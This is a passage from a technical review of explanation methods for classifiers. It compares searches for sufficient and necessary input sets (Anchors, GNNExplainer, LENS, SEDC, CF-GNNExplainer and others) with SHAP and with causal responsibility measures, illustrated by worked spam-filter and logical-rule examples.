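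$$P(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The authors set $\delta = 0.05$, so a returned rule has at least a 95 percent chance of being precise enough. Its coverage may not be the highest possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students, who tried to predict a classifier's decisions on new cases and could answer "I don't know". For a classifier that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for only 43.1 percent of cases, but all of those predictions were right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89.2 percent of cases and were right in 68.3 percent of them. The LIME group therefore made more correct predictions overall, about 61 per hundred cases, along with about 28 wrong ones. Anchors mainly helped people know when the explanation did not apply. After a second explanation, the anchor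 group no longer had higher precision, with 87.4 percent of its predictions correct compared with 89.9 percent for the LIME group.

Anchors can be very long when a case is close to the boundary between two decisions. One person in the income data had a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded facts about them. For text, *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that the method can leave out a relevant word if it occurs too many times, even for a simple if-then classifier.

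The explanations in the original paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes each. With larger models, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors*, one explanation can take several hours in some settings. To shorten this, they store short, unfinished rules from earlier cases. For a new case, the program finds a similar earlier one, replaces the words or image regions in its rule with the closest matches from the new case, and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. On the language model Llama 3 (8B), this made the search 8.74 times faster and reduced the number of samples by 87 percent.

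### Learning a mask on a graph

Another approach replaces the search over sets with a search over masks. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, did this for graph neural networks. They look for a small part of the graph, $G_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the network's output $Y$. Leaving node attributes aside, this is

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

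$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph that minimises the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

Certainty is not quite what the factual test requires. A subgraph that gave the wrong class of two a probability of 0.99 would have an entropy of 0.08 bits, while one that gave the original class 0.80 would have 0.72 bits. The formula would prefer the first. Ying and colleagues also give a version that avoids this problem by raising the probability of the original class $c$ directly:

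$$\min_M \; -\log P(Y = c \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\, X)$$

$A$ is the table of links, $X$ holds the node attributes, and $M$ is a table of adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in $M$ into a mask value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent changes $M$ in small steps to lower this quantity, while added penalties favour small masks with values close to 0 or 1. The program then drops the links with low mask values. It can learn a second mask for node attributes in the same way.

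This avoids testing subsets one by one and requires learning only one mask value for each possible link in the relevant part of the graph. But the method does not guarantee a sufficient set, let alone the smallest one. Its derivation assumes that the quantity being minimised is convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true for neural networks, so the descent can settle on a poor solution. The descent also uses partly weakened links, whereas the final subgraph either keeps a link at full strength or removes it. An analyst should therefore run the factual test again on the final subgraph.

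In one experiment, Ying and colleagues attached 80 small "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph of 300 nodes. They trained a network to tell whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one, and treated the links of the house as the correct explanation. Across four datasets of this kind, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1 percent more accurate than methods based on gradients or on a network's own attention weights, and the largest gain was 43.0 percent. However, they set the size of each explanation to the size of the planted shape, which an analyst would not normally know. They also scored explanations by how well they matched that shape, although a network may have learned to rely on something else.

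### Trying every set

With few inputs, an analyst can avoid most of these compromises by trying every set. LENS, the procedure in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, gives each set a probability of sufficiency. In the notation used here, this is

$$PS(S) = P\big(f(v_S,\, R_{\bar S}) = c\big)$$

where the values $R$ come from reference cases. If these are cases that received the opposite decision, the measure comes close to Pearl's PS, which also starts from cases without the effect.

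LENS works from smaller sets to larger ones. It accepts a set if its probability of sufficiency is at least $\tau$, and skips any set that contains one already accepted. The user can specify another order of preference, such as how hard each input is to change. For the spam filter, LENS would return both "prize" and the pair "bank" and "transfer". It also reports the share of cases with the same decision that match at least one accepted set.

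If the probabilities are exact, LENS finds every minimal set and no others. If it has to estimate the probabilities from samples, it finds as many minimal sets as any method can at the same false positive rate. The number of sets to check doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. The paper recommends grouping inputs, and its spam experiment treats an email as a handful of parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

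In a comparison on 100 cases from a German credit dataset, with $\tau$ set to 0.9, the rule from Anchors fell short of the threshold in 14 cases and LENS never did. The gap is less impressive than it looks because Anchors was set to allow a 10 percent chance of failure, so 14 misses could be bad luck, and because LENS discards any set whose estimate is too low. A second comparison used SHAP, which scores each input by its average contribution across many sets. For 50 cases, the best LENS set of each size from one to nine had a higher average probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked inputs, so the inputs that rank highest individually do not necessarily make the best set.

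### Redundant inputs

Methods that learn a mask, like GNNExplainer, have to balance the score against the size of the set. If the penalty for size is too weak, they keep unnecessary inputs. Suppose a method explains the spam filter's decision by minimising $-\log p + \lambda |S|$, where $p$ is the probability of spam and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each word kept. This gives $0.105 + 2\lambda$ for the pair "bank" and "transfer", and $0.223 + \lambda$ for "prize" alone. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.118, the method picks the pair, although one word is enough. If $\lambda$ is above about 2.08, it keeps nothing, which fails the factual test. The right range depends on the classifier and the case, so a penalty that works for one email may be wrong for another.

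Bassan and colleagues face the same trade-off in a newer approach, which trains a network to produce a sufficient set along with each decision. During training, the network runs once on the full case and again on only the inputs it chose. The loss has one term for accuracy, one for keeping the decision the same on the second run, and one for the size of the set. Without the size term, the sets tend to grow, since larger sets are more likely to be sufficient. The researchers report that this approach is much faster than searching for a sufficient set afterwards and gives similar accuracy. But it cannot explain a network that someone else has already trained, and training encourages sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it, so each set still needs a factual test.

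### Sets too small to mean anything

A set can also be sufficient but make no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten classes. They kept only the 5 percent of pixels that survived longest in backward selection and set the rest to zero. One network's accuracy was 92.5 percent on both the full images and these scattered pixels, but no better than guessing on random sets of the same size. Four people shown the chosen pixels from 100 images named the right class only 19.2 percent of the time.

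On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9 percent of the pixels to be at least 90 percent confident. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a photograph of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

To test whether the networks are merely overconfident on strange images, the researchers trained new networks on only the 5 percent subsets. The new networks were about as accurate on matching subsets of new images as ordinary networks are on full images. The researchers concluded that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the data. One weakness of this evidence is that the pixels' positions may reveal the class even if their colours don't, because the original network chose the pixels to support its own decision.

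The subsets also depended heavily on the network. One network was 94.8 percent accurate on its own subsets, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, was only 25.8 percent accurate on them. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) suggests that some sufficient sets depend less on the network. It learns a mask on a vision transformer, keeps the top 10 percent of pixels and fills in the rest. The transformer kept 58.8 percent of its probability for the class, and a convolutional network that had no part in choosing the pixels kept 53.6 percent. The experiment covered only 100 images, all classified correctly by both networks. It also differs from the earlier experiment in its data, replacement values and number of pixels kept, so it isn't clear which difference made the pixels transferable.

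Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found that tiny sufficient sets are still common in newer networks. They compared 15 ImageNet classifiers using ReX, a program that covers parts of an image, ranks pixels by how much they seem to contribute, and adds them back until the original decision returns. The average set was about 5 percent of the image for EVA Giant, a billion-parameter transformer, and about 25 percent for an older Inception network. The sets from different types of network overlapped little.

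Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large networks may be overfitting, or learning quirks of their training data. But these networks were also among the most accurate in the study. Nearly all the covered images were unlike the training data, so a small set might instead show that a network handles missing pixels well. Set size is also an unreliable sign of errors. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they had slightly larger sets. Part of the difference may be that Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the class be ranked first.

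### One set out of several

Even a small and sensible set may be only one of many sufficient sets. Anchors returns a single rule, and GNNExplainer returns a single subgraph. Sufficient Input Subsets can return several sets, but they never overlap. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the pairs $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$ are both sufficient. Sufficient Input Subsets finds one pair and deletes it, and the remaining input is not enough for a second set. LENS would find both pairs, but it can't handle a photograph with thousands of pixels.

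For images, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a beam search, which follows several promising sets at once, to collect as many minimal sets of regions as it can. A set counts as sufficient if blurring the rest of the image leaves at least 90 percent of the original score. Kelly and colleagues object to such thresholds because meeting them does not guarantee the same decision. If the original class won with a probability of 0.30, a set that gives it 0.27 would pass even if another class now had 0.40.

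A missing set matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Suppose the sender of the email learns only that "bank" and "transfer" are enough for the spam filter to block it, and deletes both words. The email still scores 0.75 because of "prize", so the filter still blocks it.

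## The counterfactual test: finding inputs whose removal changes the decision

The sender of that email needs a set of words whose removal gets the email through. The search problem is to find the smallest set that passes the counterfactual test:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(r_S,\, v_{\bar S}) \neq c$$

A set passes this test exactly when the remaining inputs fail the factual test, so the smallest necessary set consists of the inputs outside the largest set that is not sufficient. There are again $2^n$ possible sets, but a search can start from the full case and remove only a few inputs at a time.

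### Removing words until the class changes

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, designed such a search for text. They look for a set of words whose joint removal changes a document's class, although removing only some of them does not. To remove a word, they set its count to zero. Their procedure, SEDC, works as follows:

1. Remove each word by itself and record the new class and score. Any word whose removal changes the class is a necessary set.
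2. Of the combinations that have not changed the class, take the one that lowered the score most. Try removing each other word along with it.
3. Record every combination that changes the class, and skip any larger combination that contains one already found. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The spam filter from the earlier example has a cut-off of 0.5 and gives the full email a score of 0.85. "Prize" is enough by itself for a spam decision, "bank" and "transfer" are enough together, and "lunch" slightly lowers the score.

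| Words removed | Words left | Spam probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| lunch | prize, bank, transfer | 0.90 | spam |
| prize | bank, transfer, lunch | 0.85 | spam |
| bank | prize, transfer, lunch | 0.75 | spam |
| transfer | prize, bank, lunch | 0.75 | spam |
| bank, lunch | prize, transfer | 0.80 | spam |
| bank, transfer | prize, lunch | 0.75 | spam |
| bank, prize | transfer, lunch | 0.05 | not spam |
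| transfer, lunch | prize, bank | 0.80 | spam |
| transfer, prize | bank, lunch | 0.05 | not spam |

Removing any single word does not change the decision. "Bank" and "transfer" tie for the largest drop, so the search expands "bank" first and then "transfer", and finds one necessary set each time. The sender can change the decision by deleting "prize" and either "bank" or "transfer".

For a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed contribution from each word, Martens and Provost prove that the first set SEDC finds is as small as possible. Removing the $k$ words with the largest contributions lowers the score as far as removing any $k$ words can. If that doesn't change the class, removing any other $k$ words won't either. Nonlinear classifiers have no such guarantee. Martens and Provost tried replacing words in the sets they found with smaller groups of other words. This shortened fewer than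 1 percent of the sets, by one word each, and took up to two hours per set.

They tested SEDC on a classifier that flags web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. With a limit of 30 words, it found a necessary set for 84 percent of flagged pages under a linear model, in about three seconds each. The smallest sets averaged 15 words, out of a vocabulary of 73,730. The sets varied so much that a list of the model's 2,000 highest-weighted words would not have covered half the pages. Some sets exposed mistakes. Removing just "searches" and "airline" from one harmless page reversed the decision to flag it, which suggests that the model had learned a coincidence in its training data.

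### Large weights that don't affect the decision

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) extended the search beyond text. Its method allows any replacement value, such as a column's mean, and works with any system that turns scores into decisions, including ones that combine several models. Users can also assign a cost to each change, and the search then favours the largest drop in score per unit of cost. For instance, if a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, an infinite cost on changing his sex makes the search favour changes to his habits.

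Their main argument is that scoring inputs by importance, as SHAP does, can mislead people about decisions. In their first example, three inputs all equal 1, the replacement value is 0, and the decision is "yes" if the following score is at least 1:

$$x_1 + x_2 + 10x_1x_3 + 10x_2x_3$$

The score is 22. SHAP starts with all three inputs removed, restores them one at a time in each of the six possible orders, and averages how much each input adds. This gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a weight of 6 each and $x_3$ a weight of 10. But $x_3$ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. The only minimal necessary set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

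One could apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly shows that $x_3$ is irrelevant to the decision. However, a classifier that requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets the same weights, even though removing either input would change its decision. SHAP therefore cannot distinguish "$x_1$ or $x_2$" from "$x_1$ and $x_2$", but a list of all minimal necessary sets can. In another example, an input has a weight of zero because its effects cancel out across the different orders in which inputs are added, yet removing it alone changes the decision.

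These rules are artificial, but the same thing happened with real loan data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that rejected applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 23 percent. For one of them, changing either the loan amount or income to the average would have reversed the rejection. When the researchers made the cut-off 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to change to reverse it. SHAP, restricted to these two inputs, gave each a weight of 0.5 in both situations. The researchers don't consider this a defect in SHAP, which was not designed to identify what would reverse a decision.

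Their necessary sets depended heavily on the replacement value. For another applicant, replacing the loan amount with the average reversed the rejection, because the amount was $16,122 above average. When they instead predicted each replacement value from the applicant's other details, using approved applicants as the guide, the loan amount was only $123 above the prediction. The only necessary set left was income, which was $32,568 below the prediction.

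### Deleting part of an image

A photograph has too many pixels for SEDC to test one by one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, learn a mask $m$ instead, in which 1 keeps a pixel and 0 blurs it fully. If $\Phi(v; m)$ is the altered photograph and $p_c$ is the probability of the original class, they look for

$$\min_m \; \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + p_c\big(\Phi(v; m)\big)$$

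The first term adds up how much of the photograph the mask deletes, and the second is low when the classifier no longer recognises the subject. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together over 300 steps.

In this form, the search tends to find patterns that fool the classifier. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole in front of it. Fong and Vedaldi made three changes to prevent this. They learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring values, and shift the photograph by a few random pixels at each step so that the mask cannot depend on exact positions:

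$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p_c(\Phi(v_\tau; m))\big]$$

Here $u$ runs over positions in the mask, $\nabla m(u)$ measures how sharply the mask changes at $u$, $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise sharp changes, and $v_\tau$ is the photograph shifted by $\tau$.

To compare this with other methods, they drew a box around each method's most important region and blurred everything in it. On average, their method needed the smallest box to reduce the class's probability at every level they tried, from 80 to 99 percent. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training photographs of chocolate sauce seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

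The formula lowers a probability but doesn't require a different decision, and even a low probability can be the highest among a thousand classes. As with GNNExplainer, an analyst should therefore run the test again on the final region. The result also depends on how $\lambda$ balances the two terms. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids choosing that balance by finding the best mask of a fixed area, then looking for the smallest area with a large enough effect.

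### Cutting links in a graph

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, use a similar search for graph neural networks but do require the decision to change. They explain the class of a single node by removing links near it. A mask $P$ of ones and zeros marks which links in the table $A$ to keep. As in GNNExplainer, the program adjusts a table of numbers, $\hat P$, and squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. It then rounds them, so that values of at least 0.5 keep the link and lower ones remove it. Their loss amounts to

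$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{1}\big[f(P \odot A) = c\big]\,\log p_c(P \odot A) + \beta\,(\text{number of links removed})$$

The bracket equals 1 while the decision is unchanged and 0 afterwards. At first, the program lowers the probability of the original class. Once the decision changes, only the penalty for removed links remains, which pushes the program to restore some of them. It runs for 500 steps and returns the smallest set of links whose removal changed the decision. Unlike GNNExplainer, it doesn't require the user to choose the size of the set.

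The researchers tested it on artificial graphs with planted shapes, including the "houses" described earlier.

| Planted shape | Links in the shape | Average links removed | Nodes with no set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of six nodes | 6 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Three-by-three grid | 12 | 1.5 | 7% |
| House | 6 | 2.4 | 39% |

Removing links at random eventually changed the decision for every node, so a necessary set existed even for the failures in the last column. Random removal took about 500 links per node in the graph with houses. At least 94 percent of the sets from CF-GNNExplainer contained only links inside the planted shape. Removing GNNExplainer's highest-ranked links, as many as the house contains, left the decision unchanged for 82 percent of nodes.

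### Finding the flaw in a program

Some graph neural networks look for security flaws in computer code. Each statement in a function is a node, and a link joins two statements if one passes data to the other or controls whether it runs. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, built CFExplainer to find the links whose removal changes the decision from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable". It learns a mask $\hat M$ by minimising

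$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, p_c(\tilde A) + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{BCE}(\tilde A, A), \qquad \tilde A = A \odot \sigma(\hat M)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the weakened table of links $\tilde A$ is from the original. CFExplainer then removes the eight links with the lowest mask values. To give a programmer several leads, it also tries every combination of those eight and reports the ones that change the decision. This takes at most 255 runs, which is practical only because the mask has already narrowed the choice to eight links.

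Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on functions from Big-Vul, a collection of real C and C++ code in which programmers' later repairs show which statements were at fault. They compared it with six methods that look for inputs supporting the decision. An explanation counted as correct if it included statements that the repair deleted or changed. CFExplainer's accuracy ranged from 54 to 61 percent across four detectors, an average relative improvement of 12 to 28 percent over the other methods. However, GNNExplainer tied with it on one detector and was within about two percentage points on two others. Precision was low for every method, and only about one in seven statements that CFExplainer listed was part of the repair.

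CFExplainer's advantage was clearer on the counterfactual test. For all four detectors, removing the links it chose changed the decision more often than removing the links chosen by any other method. This is unsurprising, since only CFExplainer searches for links whose removal changes the decision. The repairs are a more independent check, but an imperfect one, because the detectors may rely on patterns unrelated to the flaw. The detectors were only 71 to 72 percent accurate and missed about half of the vulnerable functions. Removing a link also doesn't necessarily correspond to a change a programmer could make to the code.

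### When single removals find nothing

The first four rows of the spam table and the rule "a or b" show the same weakness in the test. When a decision is overdetermined, no single removal changes it, so the test finds nothing. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives a real example, the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier rates it as positive with a confidence of 1.0, and still does after any one word is removed. The decision may be overdetermined, or the classifier may rate almost anything as positive. Removing larger groups of words would help distinguish these two explanations.

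Searching over groups solves the problem only if the search allows large enough groups. If twenty words are each enough for a decision by themselves, all twenty must be removed to change it. The clearest cases can therefore be the hardest to explain. With a limit of 30 words, Martens and Provost found a necessary set for 90 percent of the pages that their classifier had wrongly flagged as adult, but for only 76 percent of those it had rightly flagged. The smallest sets averaged about 9 words for the wrongly flagged pages and 15 for the rightly flagged ones.

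### Fragments of the reason

When several inputs are required together, the smallest necessary set contains just one of them. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) proves this for its method, FRED, applied to a classifier that requires all of several particular words. FRED returns only the one that occurs least often in the document. The paper calls this reassuring, since removing that word is enough to change the decision. But the explanation doesn't show that the other words matter too. The spam search has the same flaw, because the set "prize" and "bank" doesn't show that "bank" affects the decision only together with "transfer".

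This may also be why CF-GNNExplainer removed one or two links from twelve-link grids. Cutting one link can break a shape, so a small necessary set doesn't show that the network ignores the rest. The accuracy measure used there doesn't penalize leaving links out, because it counts a set as correct if all its links are inside the shape.

Listing every minimal necessary set would recover the missing inputs, but there may be too many to find. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which covers measurements over time, such as heart signals, takes another approach. It defines the probability of necessity for a set $S$ of time segments as

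$$PN(S) = P\big(f(r_S, v_{\bar S}) \neq c \;\big|\; f(v_S, r_{\bar S}) = c\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) here is the chance that removing the segments changes the decision, given that keeping only those segments preserves it. Segments that cannot preserve the decision on their own never meet this condition, so they are not counted as necessary. This measure differs from Pearl's PN, which has no such condition.

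### Which other class counts

When a classifier has more than two classes, the inputs that the counterfactual test finds depend on which alternative decisions the analyst accepts. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.45 for "husky", 0.40 for "malamute" (a similar breed) and 0.15 for "cat". Blurring the eyes might be enough to change the decision to "malamute", whereas the analyst might have to blur most of the dog to change it to "cat". The first set of pixels explains why the classifier chose one breed over the other, and the second is closer to explaining why it chose a dog breed at all.

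Lucic and colleagues count a removal as successful if the classifier switches to any other class. In the graph with houses, a node's change from "top of a house" to "middle of a house" therefore counts as much as a change to outside the house. Fong and Vedaldi usually lower the probability of one class, but in some experiments they lower the combined probability of the top five, which makes it harder to succeed by switching to a similar class. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a much stricter kind of necessary reason, a combination of values without which the classifier never assigns the class to any case. Such a combination separates the class from all the others, but none exists if the classifier can assign the class on the basis of entirely different values.

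### Decisions that depend on something missing

The counterfactual test can only show the importance of information that is present. If a bank rejects an applicant for having no credit history, there may be nothing to remove from the application that would lead to an approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore focus on decisions that need positive evidence, such as flagging a transaction as fraud, and treat the opposite decision as the default when that evidence is missing.

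Graph researchers have recently paid more attention to this limitation. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CF-GNNExplainer and CFExplainer can return only parts of the original graph. The method in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also searches over new links and changes to node attributes, so it can turn a molecule classified as mutagenic into a similar one classified as non-mutagenic, even if that requires adding a bond. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), methods that only delete links still dominate the field, and adding links is most useful where deletion does not change the decision.

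## Why the two tests give different answers

For the spam filter, the word "prize" was a sufficient set on its own, but no single word was a necessary set. Such disagreements come from the rule a classifier follows, and they are easiest to see in a short rule. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" whenever "(a and b) or (c and d)" holds. In the case being explained, the inputs a, b, c, d and e are all present, but the rule does not use e.

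| Chosen set | Decision with only this set | Factual test | Decision without this set | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one input | no | fails | yes | fails |
| a, b | yes | passes | yes | fails |
| a, c | no | fails | no | passes |
| a, b, c | yes | passes | no | passes |

The minimal sufficient sets, meaning those with no superfluous member, are {a, b} and {c, d}. Either pair alone is enough for a yes. Preventing a yes requires changing at least one member of each pair, so the minimal necessary sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The two lists involve the same four inputs but have no set in common.

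A decisive set has to contain one whole route and break the other, which takes three inputs. The four such sets are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Every input fails both tests on its own, so testing one input at a time can't distinguish a, which helps to produce the decision, from e, which is irrelevant.

### How each list determines the other

A hitting set of a list is a set that shares at least one member with every set on the list. Each minimal necessary set above is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient sets, and the reverse is also true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this duality holds for classifiers in general, given suitably strict definitions. Their proof relies on a theorem that Ray Reiter published in the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. The argument is short if adding inputs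 can never turn a yes into a no:

1. If a set misses some sufficient set entirely, removing it leaves that sufficient set intact. The decision stays "yes", so the removed set is not necessary.
2. If a set hits every sufficient set, removing it leaves no sufficient set whole. The decision changes, so the removed set is necessary.
3. If a set hits every necessary set, the inputs outside it contain no necessary set. Removing all of them cannot change the decision, so the set is sufficient.

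An analyst with the full list of one kind can therefore work out the other list without rerunning the classifier. But the lists can differ enormously in length. A rule with 20 pairs instead of two has 20 minimal sufficient sets and $2^{20}$ (more than a million) minimal necessary sets.

The argument fails if extra inputs can overturn the decision. Take the rule "p, unless q is present without r", with all three inputs present. Keeping only p gives a yes, so {p} is sufficient. Removing only r gives a no, so {r} is necessary, but the two sets have no inputs in common. Image classifiers can behave like this too. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a ResNet-50 network classifies both a whole photograph and a small region of it as a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph to that region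 changed the classification to "eft", a young newt.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues avoid the problem by considering every possible value of an input instead of one fixed replacement. An abductive explanation is a minimal set $S$ that guarantees the decision, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set $S$ that can change it:

$$\text{abductive: } \forall x\,[\,x_S = v_S \Rightarrow f(x) = c\,] \qquad \text{contrastive: } \exists x\,[\,x_{\bar S} = v_{\bar S} \text{ and } f(x) \neq c\,]$$

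For the rule with p, q and r, the only abductive explanation is {p, r}, and the contrastive ones are {p} and {r}, so the duality holds again.

The duality can also expose a missing explanation, as it does in the paper's own example. A small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The person skips anything long, and also skips short follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short, new item by a known author, the tree predicts "reads", and the paper gives "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. But the prediction has two contrastive explanations, one consisting of length alone and the other of newness and author together. Their minimal hitting sets are length with newness and length with author. "Short and by a known author" is therefore a second abductive explanation, and the tree does predict "reads" for every such item.

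### Proving that a set is sufficient

A neural network with continuous inputs has infinitely many possible cases, so an abductive explanation can't be checked by trying them all. Instead, a program called a verifier tries to prove a statement about a whole range of cases at once. One common technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a range of values for each input and computes the range each layer of the network can produce. If the whole range of final scores falls on one side of the cut-off, the decision is the same for every case. If it falls on both sides, the verifier splits the cases into smaller groups and tries again, a strategy called branch and bound.

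A verifier can guide the one-at-a-time removal described earlier. The program permanently drops an input if the remaining inputs still guarantee the decision (*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025). This takes one query per input, but the result depends on the order. In the four-input rule, trying to remove a first leaves {c, d}, while trying to remove c first leaves {a, b}. In practice, the guarantee usually covers only cases within a chosen distance of the original. According to *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), the duality still holds under that restriction.

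Existing verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) acknowledges. Recent progress has come mainly from restricting the design of the network. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up their outputs. For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reduces the number of verification queries from exponential to logarithmic in the number of inputs, and each query concerns only one small network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* allows some inputs to act jointly and needs a linear number of queries if the interactions have a suitable structure. Neither guarantee extends to ordinary networks.

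### Actual causes and responsibility

Most people would say that a is one of the causes of the "yes", even though removing it alone changes nothing. Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a theory of actual causality that can justify this judgment. It concerns the causes of one event in one case, whereas Pearl's PN and PS are probabilities over many cases. In its original form, the theory lets an analyst change some other variables, called a contingency, before testing the suspected cause. If the analyst first removes c, the decision is still "yes" because of a and b, but removing a now changes it to "no". So a is an actual cause, with {c} as its contingency. Under every contingency, e makes no difference to the decision, so it is not an actual cause.

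Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility. If $k$ is the size of the smallest contingency that works, then

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

For a, b, c and d, $k$ is 1 and the responsibility is 1/2. An input that changes the decision by itself has responsibility 1, and an input that is not an actual cause, like e, has 0. If twenty words are each enough on their own for a decision, each has a responsibility of 1/20. When extra inputs cannot overturn a decision, an input's responsibility is also 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal necessary set that contains it. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) finds the same relation in Reiter's theory of faulty systems, where a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of components whose failure would account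 for the fault.

In 2015 Halpern revised the definition so that a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. In the four-input rule, the cause is then the whole set {a, c}, and a is part of a cause. Responsibility is now 1 divided by the combined size of the cause and the contingency, so a still gets 1/2. The new kind of contingency makes a difference when one variable influences another. In the earlier two-assassin example, the analyst can test the first shot by holding fixed that the second assassin did not fire. The victim then lives without the first shot, so that shot is a cause.

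Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define a counterpart for the factual test. An input's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. Here are both measures for input a under four rules, along with its SHAP weight for the decision:

| Rule, with all inputs present | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | SHAP |
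|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a or b | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (a and b) or (c and d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (a or b) and (c or d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both kinds of responsibility distinguish the first two rules. But the last two rules get the same numbers in every column, even though the sufficient sets of one are the necessary sets of the other. None of the three scores shows which inputs work together.

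### Responsibility scores for classifiers

Inputs such as age or country can take many values, and some changes are much less realistic than others. Bertossi, Li and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses Alice a loan but grants one to an otherwise identical customer born in Luxembourg (*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, 2020). Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would reverse the decision, but this is a poor explanation because she would still be refused with nearly any other birthplace.

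Their COUNTER score takes this into account by averaging over the values that an input has in the population. Let $f$ be 1 for the original decision and 0 for the other one. For input $i$,

$$\text{COUNTER}(i) = f(v) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X_i,\, v_{\bar i})\,]$$

If changing one input never reverses the decision, its COUNTER score is zero, as it is for every input in the four-input rule. The RESP score then allows a contingency $\Gamma$. The analyst changes the inputs in $\Gamma$ to produce a case $v'$ that still gets the original decision, and calculates

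$$\text{RESP}(i) = \frac{f(v') - \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X_i,\, v'_{\bar i})\,]}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

The analyst uses the smallest $\Gamma$ that gives a nonzero score, with the new values that make the score highest. If $a$ is present in a share $p$ of the population, its RESP score is $(1 - p)/2$. When $p$ is 0.9, the score is only 0.05, because a random new value would usually leave $a$ present.

Bertossi and colleagues prove that COUNTER corresponds to only one part of the SHAP average, the part in which all the other inputs are already present. On credit-risk data, they found that the inputs RESP ranked highest closely matched an explanation drawn from the model's inner workings. This is encouraging, but that explanation may also be wrong, since it ignores how the values vary in the population.

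Both RESP and SHAP need a model of the population. The researchers tried drawing each input independently, which ignores correlations. They also tried using only the recorded cases, but that makes RESP meaningless, since few customers are alike in every respect except one.

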